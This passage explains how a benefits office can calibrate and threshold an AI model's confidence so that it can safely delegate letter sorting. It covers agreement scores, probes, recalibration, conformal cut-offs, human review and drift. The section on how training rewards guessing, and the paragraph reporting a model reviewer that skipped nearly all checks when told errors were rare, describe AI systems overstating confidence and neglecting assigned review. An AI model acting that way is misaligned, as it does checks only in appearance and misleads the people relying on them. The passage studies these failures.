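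A smaller check on newer models used 48 of the questions, with ten samples per question. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the answer was wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% of the time for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6. These questions are very hard, and a few of the official answers may be mistaken, so the office will probably see lower error rates on letters. But runs can also agree on a wrong answer for letters, for example if they all send housing appeals to the same wrong team.

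Adding a model from another supplier helps only if it makes different mistakes. On 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, about twice as often as Ding would expect by chance.

Agreement is more useful in combination with stated confidence. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open models on 17 tasks. They compared the two scores with a simple average of both, and obtained these AUROCs:

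| Score | Maths | Science and technology | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over eight answers | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement among eight answers | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both, two answers | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Both, eight answers | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Combining agreement and stated confidence over two answers worked better than using either score alone over eight. Two answers can only agree or disagree, so agreement leaves many ties, which stated confidence can break. The office could try a second run before paying for eight. But the benefit depends on the subject. On law questions, the combined score reached only 0.68 even with eight answers.

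### Asking the model to check its answer

One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it, in a second pass, whether the answer it just gave is correct. The score is usually the probability the model assigns to the word "True". *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) distinguishes this score from the probability of the answer itself and from a confidence stated in words.

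In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested whether a second pass is worth the extra computation. Five small open models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which tests science knowledge and reasoning, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Phalod took the option each model gave the highest probability as its answer, rather than having the model write one.

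There are two simple ways to do this. One averages the log-probabilities of an option's tokens, so that long options are not at a disadvantage, and the other adds them up. The second pass judged the answer chosen by averaging. For Qwen-7B, the results were:

| Score | ARC-Challenge: AUROC | ARC-Challenge: coverage at 10% error | TruthfulQA: AUROC | TruthfulQA: coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
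| Averaged probability | 0.56 | 0.9% | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Second pass | 0.89 | 46.3% | 0.67 | 0.3% |
| Summed probability | 0.75 | 33.4% | 0.74 | 11.8% |

The rise from 0.9% to 46.3% is so large partly because averaged probability, the starting point, was hardly better than chance at ranking this model's answers. Summed probability reached 33.4% without a second pass, and on TruthfulQA it clearly beat the second pass, perhaps because a model that has learned a misconception is likely to rate it as correct when asked again.

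The second pass made other models' confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, it lowered TinyLlama-1.1B's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.36, so the model tended to score its wrong answers higher than its right ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B's AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.49. Qwen-1.5B's varied with the wording of the checking prompt, from 0.55 with one prompt to 0.62 with another.

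Even where the second pass ranked answers well, its probabilities could be inaccurate. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, they differed from the observed rates by 24 points on average, compared with 17 points for averaged probability. All five models are small and old, so a current model may check itself much better. The office should still compare a second pass with the best score it can get from the first pass.

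### Reading the model's internal states

A probe is a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal state whether its answer will be right. Xi and colleagues trained one on Qwen3-14B's answers to 10,000 trivia questions, reading the internal state after the model had finished reasoning but before it wrote its answer. They then tested the probe on other collections of factual questions. On one of these, EntityQuestions, the model's stated confidence differed from the observed success rates by 53 points on average, while the probe's estimates differed by 1 point. The probe was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.81 for stated confidence.

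The probe was much better at recognising questions the model could answer than at choosing among several answers to one question. It also failed on consistent mistakes. When the model chose the same wrong option whatever the order of the options, the probe still gave that answer a 67% chance of being right.

Some of what a probe detects may be visible in the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe on a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.81, and a classifier that used only features of the text reached 0.78. An office that buys access to a closed model can't use a probe, but it may get much of the same benefit from a text classifier.

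### Asking about effort instead of confidence

A model can be asked to rate more than its confidence. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks, from coding to recognising emotions. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10: its effort, understanding, ability, confidence and self-esteem, how pleasant the task was, and how relevant it was to the model's goals. The study tested only whether these ratings predicted errors, not whether they described anything real inside the model.

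High effort was a better sign of error than low confidence for most models, especially on complex reasoning tasks. On tasks that mainly required recalling facts, ability and confidence were more informative. The best single rating raised the AUROC by 7 to 10 points over confidence, depending on model type and task difficulty. This somewhat overstates the benefit for a user, who would have to choose a rating before seeing which one worked best.

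Averaging all seven ratings made predictions worse, because pleasantness and similar ratings added mostly noise. Learning a weight for each rating from graded answers worked better.

The researchers also asked models to consider these ratings before answering and let them decline to answer. On the hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 28% of the time when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, it was right on 39% of the questions it chose to answer after considering effort, and on 42% after considering effort, ability and confidence together. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy hardly changed, rising from 52% to 53%. Sorting letters probably involves both recall and reasoning, so the office could collect effort and confidence ratings on the same letters and compare them.

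### Correcting the scores locally

The office can correct whichever score it chooses by using letters with known destinations. Medical statisticians make the same kind of correction when a model's predicted risks are wrong at a new hospital. They can shift all the predictions by adjusting the intercept, also stretch or compress them by adjusting the slope, or refit the model. Each option changes more than the one before it and needs more data.

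The earlier formula for the calibration slope covers the first two steps:

log-odds of an actual error = γ + *S* × log-odds of an error according to the score

To shift the intercept, the office keeps *S* at 1 and chooses γ so that the average is right. Its free-text letters have a stated error rate of 5% and an actual one of 12%, which gives approximately:

γ ≈ ln(0.12/0.88) − ln(0.05/0.95) = −1.99 + 2.94 = 0.95

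Adding 0.95 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of an error by about 2.6. This would be exact if every letter had the same score. When scores vary, the office has to adjust γ slightly until the corrected average is 12%. Suppose the model states 99% on a third of the 2,400 free-text letters, 97% on another third and 89% on the rest. The exact shift is then 1.01:

| Stated confidence | Error rate according to the score | After shifting the intercept | After also adjusting the slope |
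|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| 97% | 3% | 7.9% | 10.6% |
| 89% | 11% | 25.4% | 19.1% |
| Average | 5% | 12% | 12% |

The last column assumes that graded letters show a slope of 0.5, with γ = −0.40. Both corrections give the right average, but they lead to different decisions under the office's 5% rule. Using the original scores, the office would delegate two-thirds of the free-text letters. After the shift, it would delegate only the 800 letters with a stated confidence of 99%, and after the slope adjustment, none. If the last column is right, delegating those 800 letters would cost about 630 a month more than checking them.

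As with the ten letters, neither correction changes the order, so the c-statistic stays the same. It is 0.63 if the error rates in the last column are the true ones. An office whose score ranks letters poorly needs a better score, because neither correction can improve the ranking.

Refitting can improve the ranking because it uses information beyond stated confidence. The office would fit a new formula with separate weights for stated confidence, agreement, scan quality and perhaps effort. This formula is an assessor that can also use the model's answer. A typed letter and a faint scan with the same stated confidence would then get different estimates, so the ranking could change.

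The amount of graded data limits how complex a correction can be. With the office's 240 graded free-text letters and 29 errors, the 95% interval for the shift would run from about 0.6 to 1.4, so the model is clearly overconfident. The interval for the slope would run from about 0.1 to 0.9, and narrowing it to 0.4 to 0.6 would take nearly 4,000 letters. The 29 errors are also too few to estimate more than one or two weights in a refitted formula. The office has to test any correction on letters it did not use to make it.

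### When the mix of cases changes

A correction can fail elsewhere even if the model stays the same. The share of right answers at a given score is an average over the kinds of case that receive it:

share right at a score = Σ (share of kind *k* among cases with that score) × (share right for kind *k* at that score)

Suppose half of the letters scored 95% are forms and half are free text, and the model gets 99% of the forms and 91% of the free-text letters right. Its average accuracy is 95%, so the score is calibrated. If free-text letters later make up three-quarters of the letters with that score, accuracy falls to 93%, even though the model handles each kind the same way as before. Separate corrections for forms and free-text letters would avoid this problem, but each would need its own graded letters.

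Xi and colleagues measured a large failure of this sort. They corrected Qwen3-14B's stated confidence using trivia questions, of which it answered 73% correctly. On new trivia questions, the average calibration error was only 1.3 points. On three other sets of factual questions, where the model was right 26% of the time on average, the same correction left an error of 27 points, half the original 54 but still far too large for choosing what to delegate. When they moved their probe from factual questions to maths, it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer accurate.

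### Why a low calibration error can mislead

Researchers usually summarise calibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort answers into bins by score, measure the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and take a weighted average:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin *b*) × |average score in *b* − share right in *b*|

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant score, like the flat one for the ten letters, can have an ECE of zero. Xi and colleagues found something close to this when they tested Qwen3-14B on the MMLU exam questions. The model stated about 90% confidence for almost every answer and was right roughly 84% of the time. Its ECE was much better than on trivia questions (0.085 compared with 0.178), but its AUROC was worse (0.73 compared with 0.83).

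When confidence scores are high, expected calibration error (ECE) also makes serious miscalibration look small. If the model stated 99.5% confidence on forms and was right on 98% of them, the ECE would be only 0.015, although the model would be making four times as many errors as its scores implied. The ratio of observed to expected errors makes this obvious.

Wide bins can even hide that a model is more confident where it is less accurate. Suppose the model gives 99% confidence on half the letters and is right on 94% of them, and gives 91% on the other half and is right on 96%. With ten equal bins, every score falls in the top one, where average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is zero. Yet an office applying its 5% rule to these scores would delegate the half with 6% errors and check the half with 4%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues prefer the Brier score partly because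 it needs no bins, although the useless flat score got the better Brier score on the ten letters.

### How training can reward guessing

Overconfidence may come partly from how developers train and test models. Kalai and colleagues observe that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a chance *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so it does at least as well as declining to answer. Developers who optimise models for these tests therefore encourage guessing. Xi and colleagues note the same effect in reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, because a lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model was sure of.

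Partial credit for expressing uncertainty may not remove the incentive to guess. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), WildBench, which grades replies to real users out of ten, gives some of this credit. But its rubric suggests a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with minor falsehoods.

This is a better explanation of why a model answers when it should decline than of why it states 95% confidence instead of 88%. A reward that ignores the stated percentage gives the model no direct reason to inflate it or to get it right. The people who rate answers during training may give the model some reason to inflate it, since they often prefer confident answers.

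*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats the reward for guessing as one of several explanations for hallucination. Another is a mathematical argument that no language model can be right on every possible input. If that argument holds, better scoring can't eliminate errors, but a model could still attach low confidence to many of them. A third is that people reward answers they agree with. If so, changing how benchmarks score "I don't know" would solve only part of the problem.

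Models also differ in how readily they guess. In *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, an engineer asked four models for the scores of sports finals with web search turned off. For finals played after each model's training data ended, Gemini 3 Flash answered 69% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 13% of the time, and ChatGPT-5-mini never answered. The test was small and cannot show which part of training caused the difference, but it suggests current methods don't force every model to guess.

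Developers can also reward honest percentages directly. Suppose a model states confidence *c* in an answer that has a chance *p* of being right, and training subtracts the squared error. The average penalty is:

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*²

This is smallest when *c* = *p*, so the model does best by stating the true chance. Xi and colleagues instead replaced the confidence statements in Qwen3-14B's answers with their probe's estimates, then trained the model's base version on the edited answers. On unfamiliar sets of factual questions, the ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.11, the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.78, and accuracy rose slightly. The original model's internal states therefore contained better information about its errors than its stated percentages did.

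For agents, Rabanser and colleagues likewise found better calibration in recent models. The office should therefore estimate its shift again when a supplier releases a new version. If that version is less overconfident, the current shift of about 1 could make the corrected scores too low.

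## Choosing which answers to accept and which to hand to a reviewer

Once the benefits office has a confidence score, it has to decide how high the score must be before nobody checks the letter. Suppose it has built a better score for free-text letters from the model's stated confidence, the agreement between two runs and the scan quality. It then grades 600 new free-text letters, of which the model missorted 72, and tries four cut-offs:

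| Accept if score is at least | Letters accepted | Coverage | Errors | Selective error | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 150 | 25% | 1 | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| 0.90 | 250 | 42% | 5 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| 0.80 | 350 | 58% | 14 | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| 0 (accept everything) | 600 | 100% | 72 | 12.0% | 14.4% |

The *risk–coverage curve* plots selective error against coverage for every possible cut-off. The curve stays low until coverage is high if the score ranks letters well, and is roughly flat at 12% if the score is unrelated to errors.

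Researchers often compare whole curves by the area under them, where smaller is better, but that area includes levels of coverage the office would never use.

### Testing from the strictest cut-off down

The office wants the lowest cut-off whose true selective error is below 5%. The last column of the table gives the *Clopper–Pearson bound*, the same one-sided bound that the office used for forms.

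The office can then choose a cut-off in four steps:

1. Before seeing any grades, list the cut-offs to try, strictest first.
2. Grade a random sample of letters.
3. Calculate the upper bound for the first cut-off. If it is below 5%, move on to the next one.
4. At the first failure, stop and use the last cut-off that passed.

Here 0.95 and 0.90 pass but 0.80 fails, so the office uses 0.90. It would have to stop testing at 0.80 even if some lower cut-off had a bound below 5%.

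*Learn then Test* (2021) calls this *fixed-sequence testing*. A cut-off is unsafe if its true selective error is above 5%. Because the procedure stops at the first cut-off that fails, the office can end up with an unsafe one only if the first unsafe cut-off on the list passes. That happens by luck at most 5% of the time, so the procedure picks an unsafe cut-off at most 5% of the time, however long the list is. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that this holds even if selective error doesn't rise steadily as the cut-off falls.

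The list shouldn't begin with too strict a cut-off. If only 40 letters scored at least 0.99, the upper bound would be 7.2% even with no errors, and the office would have to stop without accepting anything. A cut-off needs at least 59 accepted letters to pass. *I-CALM* (2026) describes a version that splits the 5% among several starting points. With two starting points, the bound at 0.90 would rise to 4.6% and still pass.

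The bound also assumes that the letters are independent. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) keeps one answer at random when a problem has several, and the office could likewise keep one letter at random from each claimant.

### Why the best-looking cut-off disappoints

Observed error rates vary by chance. If a cut-off accepts 250 letters and its true selective error is 6%, the observed error will be 5% or less about a quarter of the time. So a manager who skips the bounds and takes the lowest cut-off with an observed error below 5%, which is 0.80, could end up with a true error above 5%.

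Searching for a cut-off makes this worse because the manager is likely to pick one that was lucky in this sample. Calculating a bound for each cut-off isn't enough if the manager keeps trying others after one fails. If ten unsafe cut-offs each had a 5% chance of passing, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%. The real figure would be lower because the cut-offs share many of the same letters, but it would still be above the intended 5%.

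*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* reports the same mistake in an earlier version of its own software, which searched every cut-off without the stopping rule.

Another valid method, called a *Bonferroni correction*, is to divide the 5% by the number of cut-offs. The office could then check the cut-offs in any order, but a longer list would raise the bound at each one. With 100 cut-offs, the bound at 0.90 would rise from 4.2% to about 6.8%, and no cut-off in the table would pass.

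### The next hundred letters

The office has another reason to stop at 0.90. Lowering the cut-off to 0.80 would add 100 letters from the sample, with 14 − 5 = 9 errors. Accepting them would cost 9 × 60 = 540, while checking them would cost 300. The average error rate at 0.80 is only 4% because it includes the 250 safer letters.

If the office graded four times as many letters and found the same rates, the bound at 0.80 would fall just below 5% and the cut-off would pass, but the office would still lose money by using it. So the bound should cover all the letters the office accepts, while the cost rule should apply to the letters that each lower cut-off would add.

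The office receives 2,400 free-text letters a month. With a cut-off of 0.90, it would accept the model's answers for about 1,000 of them. That would save 3,000 in checks and add about 20 errors, which would cost 1,200, so the office's total monthly cost would fall from 9,120 to about 7,320. With a cut-off of 0.80, the total would be about 8,280. Grading the 600 letters is a one-time cost of 1,800, which the office would recover in a month with the 0.90 cut-off.

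### Confidence bounds and averages

Fixed-sequence testing is one of many *conformal* and related methods, which use a graded sample to control a system's errors without assuming that its scores are accurate. These methods usually require the graded sample and the new cases to be exchangeable. Several papers from 2026 adapt them to language models.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, tested confidence bounds on seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their theorem applies a Bonferroni correction to a list of cut-offs fixed in advance. But their printed algorithm tests every observed score as a cut-off at the full 5% level and continues after one fails, so neither the theorem nor the argument for fixed-sequence testing covers it. Even so, average errors on the test questions stayed below the limit in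 nearly every case.

Their results also show how much the choice of bound matters. For *n* accepted letters, the simpler *Hoeffding bound* is:

observed rate + √(ln(1/0.05) / 2*n*)

For the office's cut-off of 0.90, this gives 9.7% instead of 4.2%. On trivia questions with a 5% limit, the Hoeffding bound gave no acceptable cut-off for six of the seven models in any of 100 random splits of the data. The Clopper–Pearson bound gave one for five models in at least 96 splits, and accepted 39% to 72% of their answers.

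*LEC* (2025) instead controls the average error over all the samples a user might have drawn. It takes the lowest cut-off at which the number of errors plus one is no more than 5% of the number of accepted answers. Among the office's four cut-offs, this rule gives 0.80, where 14 errors plus one is 15, below the limit of 17.5. For one model on a set of common-sense questions, LEC's error rate among accepted answers averaged 4.97% over 500 splits. That is so close to 5% that many of the individual splits probably exceeded the limit. Dong and Shinnou's method averaged 4.3% for the same model and questions.

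*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example in which even LEC's average exceeds the limit. As the cut-off falls, each correct answer added makes the condition easier to meet, and each wrong one makes it harder. The condition may therefore hold, fail and hold again, so the lowest cut-off that meets it may do so by luck. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the excess error from such a search grows only with the logarithm of the number of cut-offs, and shrinks as the sample grows.

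To correct for choosing a cut-off on the same data, Wang, Ye and colleagues first use separate data to find a cut-off with an error rate safely below the limit. They then use the final sample to lower that cut-off at most slightly, so that the spare margin covers any error this could add. This is very cautious. Even if the office knew that its true error and coverage at 0.90 matched the table, one version of the method would let it go only about five letters further down its list of 600.

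The result is still an average over possible samples, so the one cut-off the office uses can have a selective error above 5% as long as other samples would have given lower errors. A confidence bound is more useful to an office that will choose a cut-off once and use it for a year.

### A cut-off for each group

A limit on the overall error rate doesn't guarantee that the error rate is that low for each kind of letter. Suppose 50 of the 250 accepted letters are handwritten, and they contain four of the five errors. The model gets 8% of the accepted handwritten letters wrong but only 0.5% of the typed ones. As with calibration, a change in the mix of letters could push the overall error rate above 5%.

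*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* describes a method that sets a cut-off for each group and divides the permitted chance of a mistake among the groups. An answer that fails its own group's cut-off can still pass that of a broader group. The method sets the broader group's cut-off using only the cases left over from the narrower groups.

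The paper tested this on science exam questions with a limit of 10%. When the mix of easy and hard questions changed, a single cut-off exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. In a test where the mix stayed the same, the group method kept the two more accurate models within the limit in all 500 trials. But it accepted only 48% of their answers, compared with 85% and 70% for a single cut-off.

The correction accounts for the number of groups but not for the 100 cut-offs that the method searches within each group. A single cut-off chosen by the same kind of search exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials, about twice the intended 5%. The uncorrected search, together with chance variation in the test questions, is a more likely cause than the small sample the paper cites, because a Clopper–Pearson bound is valid at any sample size.

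Small groups are also hard to approve. With two groups sharing the 5%, each needs at least 72 accepted letters to pass the office's limit, even with no errors, so 50 handwritten letters are too few.

### When future letters are different

Bounds based on a fixed sample may not hold if future letters differ from the graded ones. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested such guarantees on numerical predictions such as the strength of concrete. Each method's ranges were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. Conformal methods achieved this on data like their graded sample. On conditions outside it, such as concrete older than any tested before, the ranges from the 11 methods that always gave one contained the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average.

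The twelfth method reweighted the graded cases to resemble the new ones. Its ranges contained the true value about 95% of the time, but it gave no range for 85% of the new cases. For concrete, the ranges it did give contained the true value only 67% of the time.

Online methods avoid relying on an old sample by updating as new results arrive. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) keeps a running total for each cut-off, which an operator can check at any time. In a simple version for the office's 5% limit, the total starts at 1. Every accepted answer that turns out to be right multiplies it by 1.032, and every wrong one multiplies it by 0.4. If the true selective error is 5%, the total doesn't grow on average:

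0.95 × 1.032 + 0.05 × 0.4 ≈ 1

The chance that the total ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the operator checks it. Reaching 20 is good evidence that the error rate is lower. The office's 245 right and 5 wrong answers at 0.90 would bring the total to about 21, just above that threshold. However, good results from before a change could hide bad ones after it, so the method starts new totals for new periods.

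Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, do not assume that the stream of questions is stable. Their method works even if an adversary chooses each question after seeing how the system behaved on earlier ones. It picks a cut-off at random for each question, favouring cut-offs that have done well so far, and learns from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answer. It can use one result to judge many cut-offs. For example, if the system accepts an answer with a score of 0.93 and the answer turns out to be wrong, every cut-off up to 0.93 would have led to the same mistake.

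Their guarantee limits the excess errors, meaning the number of wrong answers accepted minus 5% of all accepted answers. The expected excess grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of questions. If the constant in that formula were 1, there could be 100 excess errors after 10,000 letters and 1,000 after a million. The excess would fall from 1% of letters to 0.1%, but the office could still have a very bad month after a change. The office would also need to find out whether each accepted answer was right, but nobody checks delegated letters at the time.

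With a 5% limit and a 5% chance of a mistake, the guarantees compare as follows:

| Method | What it guarantees | If the letters change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-sequence testing | A 95% chance of drawing a sample that leads to a cut-off with a true selective error of at most 5% | Can fail |
| Dong and Shinnou's theorem | The same, with a correction for the number of cut-offs | Can fail |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | A selective error of at most 5% on average over possible final samples and future letters, with 95% confidence in the margin of the starting cut-off | Can fail |
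| A separate cut-off for each group | A 95% chance that every group is within the limit, if the correction also covers the cut-offs searched | Survives a new mix of groups, but can fail if letters within a group change or fall back on a broader group's cut-off |
| *Conformal Selective Acting* | At most a 5% chance of ever approving a given cut-off that is unsafe throughout the period | Needs new results and a new total |
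| Lee and colleagues | Expected excess errors that grow no faster than roughly the square root of the number of letters | Holds in the long run |

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know". TruthRL does this by giving the model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compared TruthRL with cut-offs set outside the model, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL made fewer errors than a cut-off applied to the original model when both answered the same share of questions.

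To find out why, the paper splits selective error into parts:

selective error = *e*/*c* − *A* − *D* × (1 − *c*)/*c*

Here *e* is the original model's error rate when it answers everything, and *c* is coverage. *A* is the number of wrong answers that training corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong, divided by the number of answers accepted. *D* is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. At the office's cut-off of 0.90, *e* is 12%, *c* is 250/600, *A* is 0 because the model hasn't changed, and *D* is 67/350, or 19%. The formula gives 28.8% − 26.8% = 2%, as in the table.

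For TruthRL, *D* averaged 84.3%. A cut-off based on *semantic entropy*, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, reached 84.6% without any training. A cut-off based on the average probability of the answer's tokens reached only 59.5%, so TruthRL seems better at deciding when to abstain only when compared with this weaker method. Its remaining advantage came from *A*, which averaged about 5 points, so TruthRL was mainly better at answering.

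This suggested training a model only to answer correctly and then setting a cut-off with a probe of its internal states. Compared with three versions of TruthRL that used different rewards for abstaining, this approach had a selective error 1.5 points lower on average at the same coverage, and its error was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The gain came from the one reasoning model, where it was about 5 points. On the other two models, the approach was slightly worse on average. All three are small models that were tested on hard questions, and their selective errors averaged around 26%, far too high for office work.

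A cut-off outside the model is also easier to adjust than abstention trained into it. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining and retraining the model moved its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases, and sometimes in the wrong direction. If the cost of an error doubles, the office can change its cut-off the same day, without access to the model's weights.

### When there are too few reviewers

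At a cut-off of 0.90, the office sends about 1,400 free-text letters a month to its clerks for checking. Suppose the clerks have time for only 1,000. The other 400 have to wait or go unchecked, and skipping the check does the least harm for letters scoring between 0.80 and 0.90. Each of these has a 9% chance of error, so leaving it unchecked costs 5.40 on average. The office should therefore pay for overtime if each check costs less than 5.40, even if that is more than the usual 3.

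Without overtime, the office can clear the queue only by using a cut-off of 0.80, which failed its 5% test. The office should state in its written rule whether meeting the 5% limit or clearing the queue takes priority, because otherwise a clerk will decide under pressure.

The burden of handing over a case also changes from day to day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system whose human experts have limited time, so another case burdens them more when they are busy. The system learns only from the cases it hands over, and that feedback arrives late. An office that lowers its cut-off when the queue is long has the same difficulty, because it stops collecting evidence about the letters it has begun to accept.

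The number of available reviews should be a maximum that need not be reached. In a simulation for environmental monitoring, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) found that requiring each method to use an exact number of reviews could raise costs, because some reviews cost more than the errors they prevented.

### When reviewers are wrong

That simulation also varied the reviewers' accuracy, while the system chose which cases to hand over as if reviewers never made mistakes. Without review, the system was right 92.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 93.6% with reviewers who were right 95% of the time, but fell to 91.3% with reviewers who were right 90% of the time.

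The office's clerks missort 2.5% of letters on average. At that rate, checking 100 letters that score between 0.80 and 0.90 costs 300 for the clerks' time and 150 for the mistakes they leave. Accepting the model's answers costs 540, so checking still saves 90. But letters with low scores may be hard for people too. If clerks missorted more than 4% of the letters in this range, accepting the model's answers would cost less.

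Reviewers who see the model's answer may also accept it when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. To make the system look trustworthy, the researchers gave only correct suggestions for the first ten images, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the size of the effect may differ in practice. In the office, a clerk has to read the letter anyway, so hiding the model's answer removes the problem and adds no work.

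Using a model as the reviewer doesn't necessarily help. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to check financial summaries written by another model, and told it how often the drafts contained errors. In almost every review, it checked either nothing or everything. When told the error rate was 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. The reviewer could find the errors, since it corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed one. An office that uses a model as its reviewer should therefore specify what to look up, and count the look-ups.

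Trials with doctors have had mixed results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Many physicians evidently didn't make good use of the model's answers, so a hospital that judged the model by its users' scores would have underestimated it.

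Expert review was more useful in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of a language model called AMIE. General cardiologists found clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of its responses. They caught most of these, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with the model than without it. Invented details may be easier to catch than errors of judgement, because a doctor can check them against the patient's record.

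### Learning when the reviewer does better

A confidence cut-off is based only on how likely the model is to be wrong, while *learned deferral* also takes into account how likely the reviewer is to be wrong on the same case. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built such a system, CoDoC, and described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023).

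CoDoC sits between an existing diagnostic model and the clinicians, and needs only a confidence score from the model. It uses the score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis from past cases to estimate whether the clinician or the model does better at each score. It then hands cases to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better. Because few patients in a screening programme have the disease, many different cut-offs may fit the past cases equally well, and some of them will work badly on new patients. CoDoC reduces this problem by smoothing its estimates across neighbouring scores.

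The researchers tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had cancer. In the English programme, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third gives an opinion if needed. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than this process while detecting the same share of cancers, and it reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. It also improved three of five commercial systems that look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, cutting false positives by 5% to 15%. For the other two, no rule based on the confidence score could have helped significantly.

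These results come from old records, in which the clinicians had read every image. If clinicians used CoDoC, they would see mainly the cases it handed over and might read those differently. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system for staging liver fibrosis that reduced the number of scans needing a radiologist by 74% to 92%.

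Only a trial in real use can show how reviewers behave once the system chooses their cases. Ya Libnan's *AI helped doctors find 29% more breast cancers* (2026) describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI support. Radiologists with AI support found more cancers and did far fewer readings. In November 2026, England launched a larger trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

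The office can try learned deferral on the 600 letters it has already graded, if it also recorded where a clerk first sent each one. It can then compare the clerks' errors with the model's in each score range. If clerks missort 15% of the faintest scans and the model missorts 12%, handing those letters to a clerk adds cost and errors. The office would do better to ask the claimant for a clearer copy.

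## Checking that the estimate still holds after delegation begins

With a cut-off of 0.90, the benefits office delegates about 2,600 letters a month: all 1,600 forms and about 1,000 free-text letters. The office estimated its error rates from letters that arrived before delegation began, and those estimates become less accurate as the letters, the office and the model change. A change in performance over time is called *drift*, and medical researchers have measured it over decades.

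Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die in hospital, and 4.1% did. At the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% did. The predicted risk rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, while better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare probably kept the actual risk down. The c-statistic, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so a hospital that monitored only ranking would not have noticed the growing overestimate.

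The same happened with models of acute kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals. Researchers built them on patients admitted in 2003 and tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. The c-statistics stayed at about 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The researchers tried several algorithms, including neural networks, and all of them drifted.

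### When acting on a prediction makes it wrong

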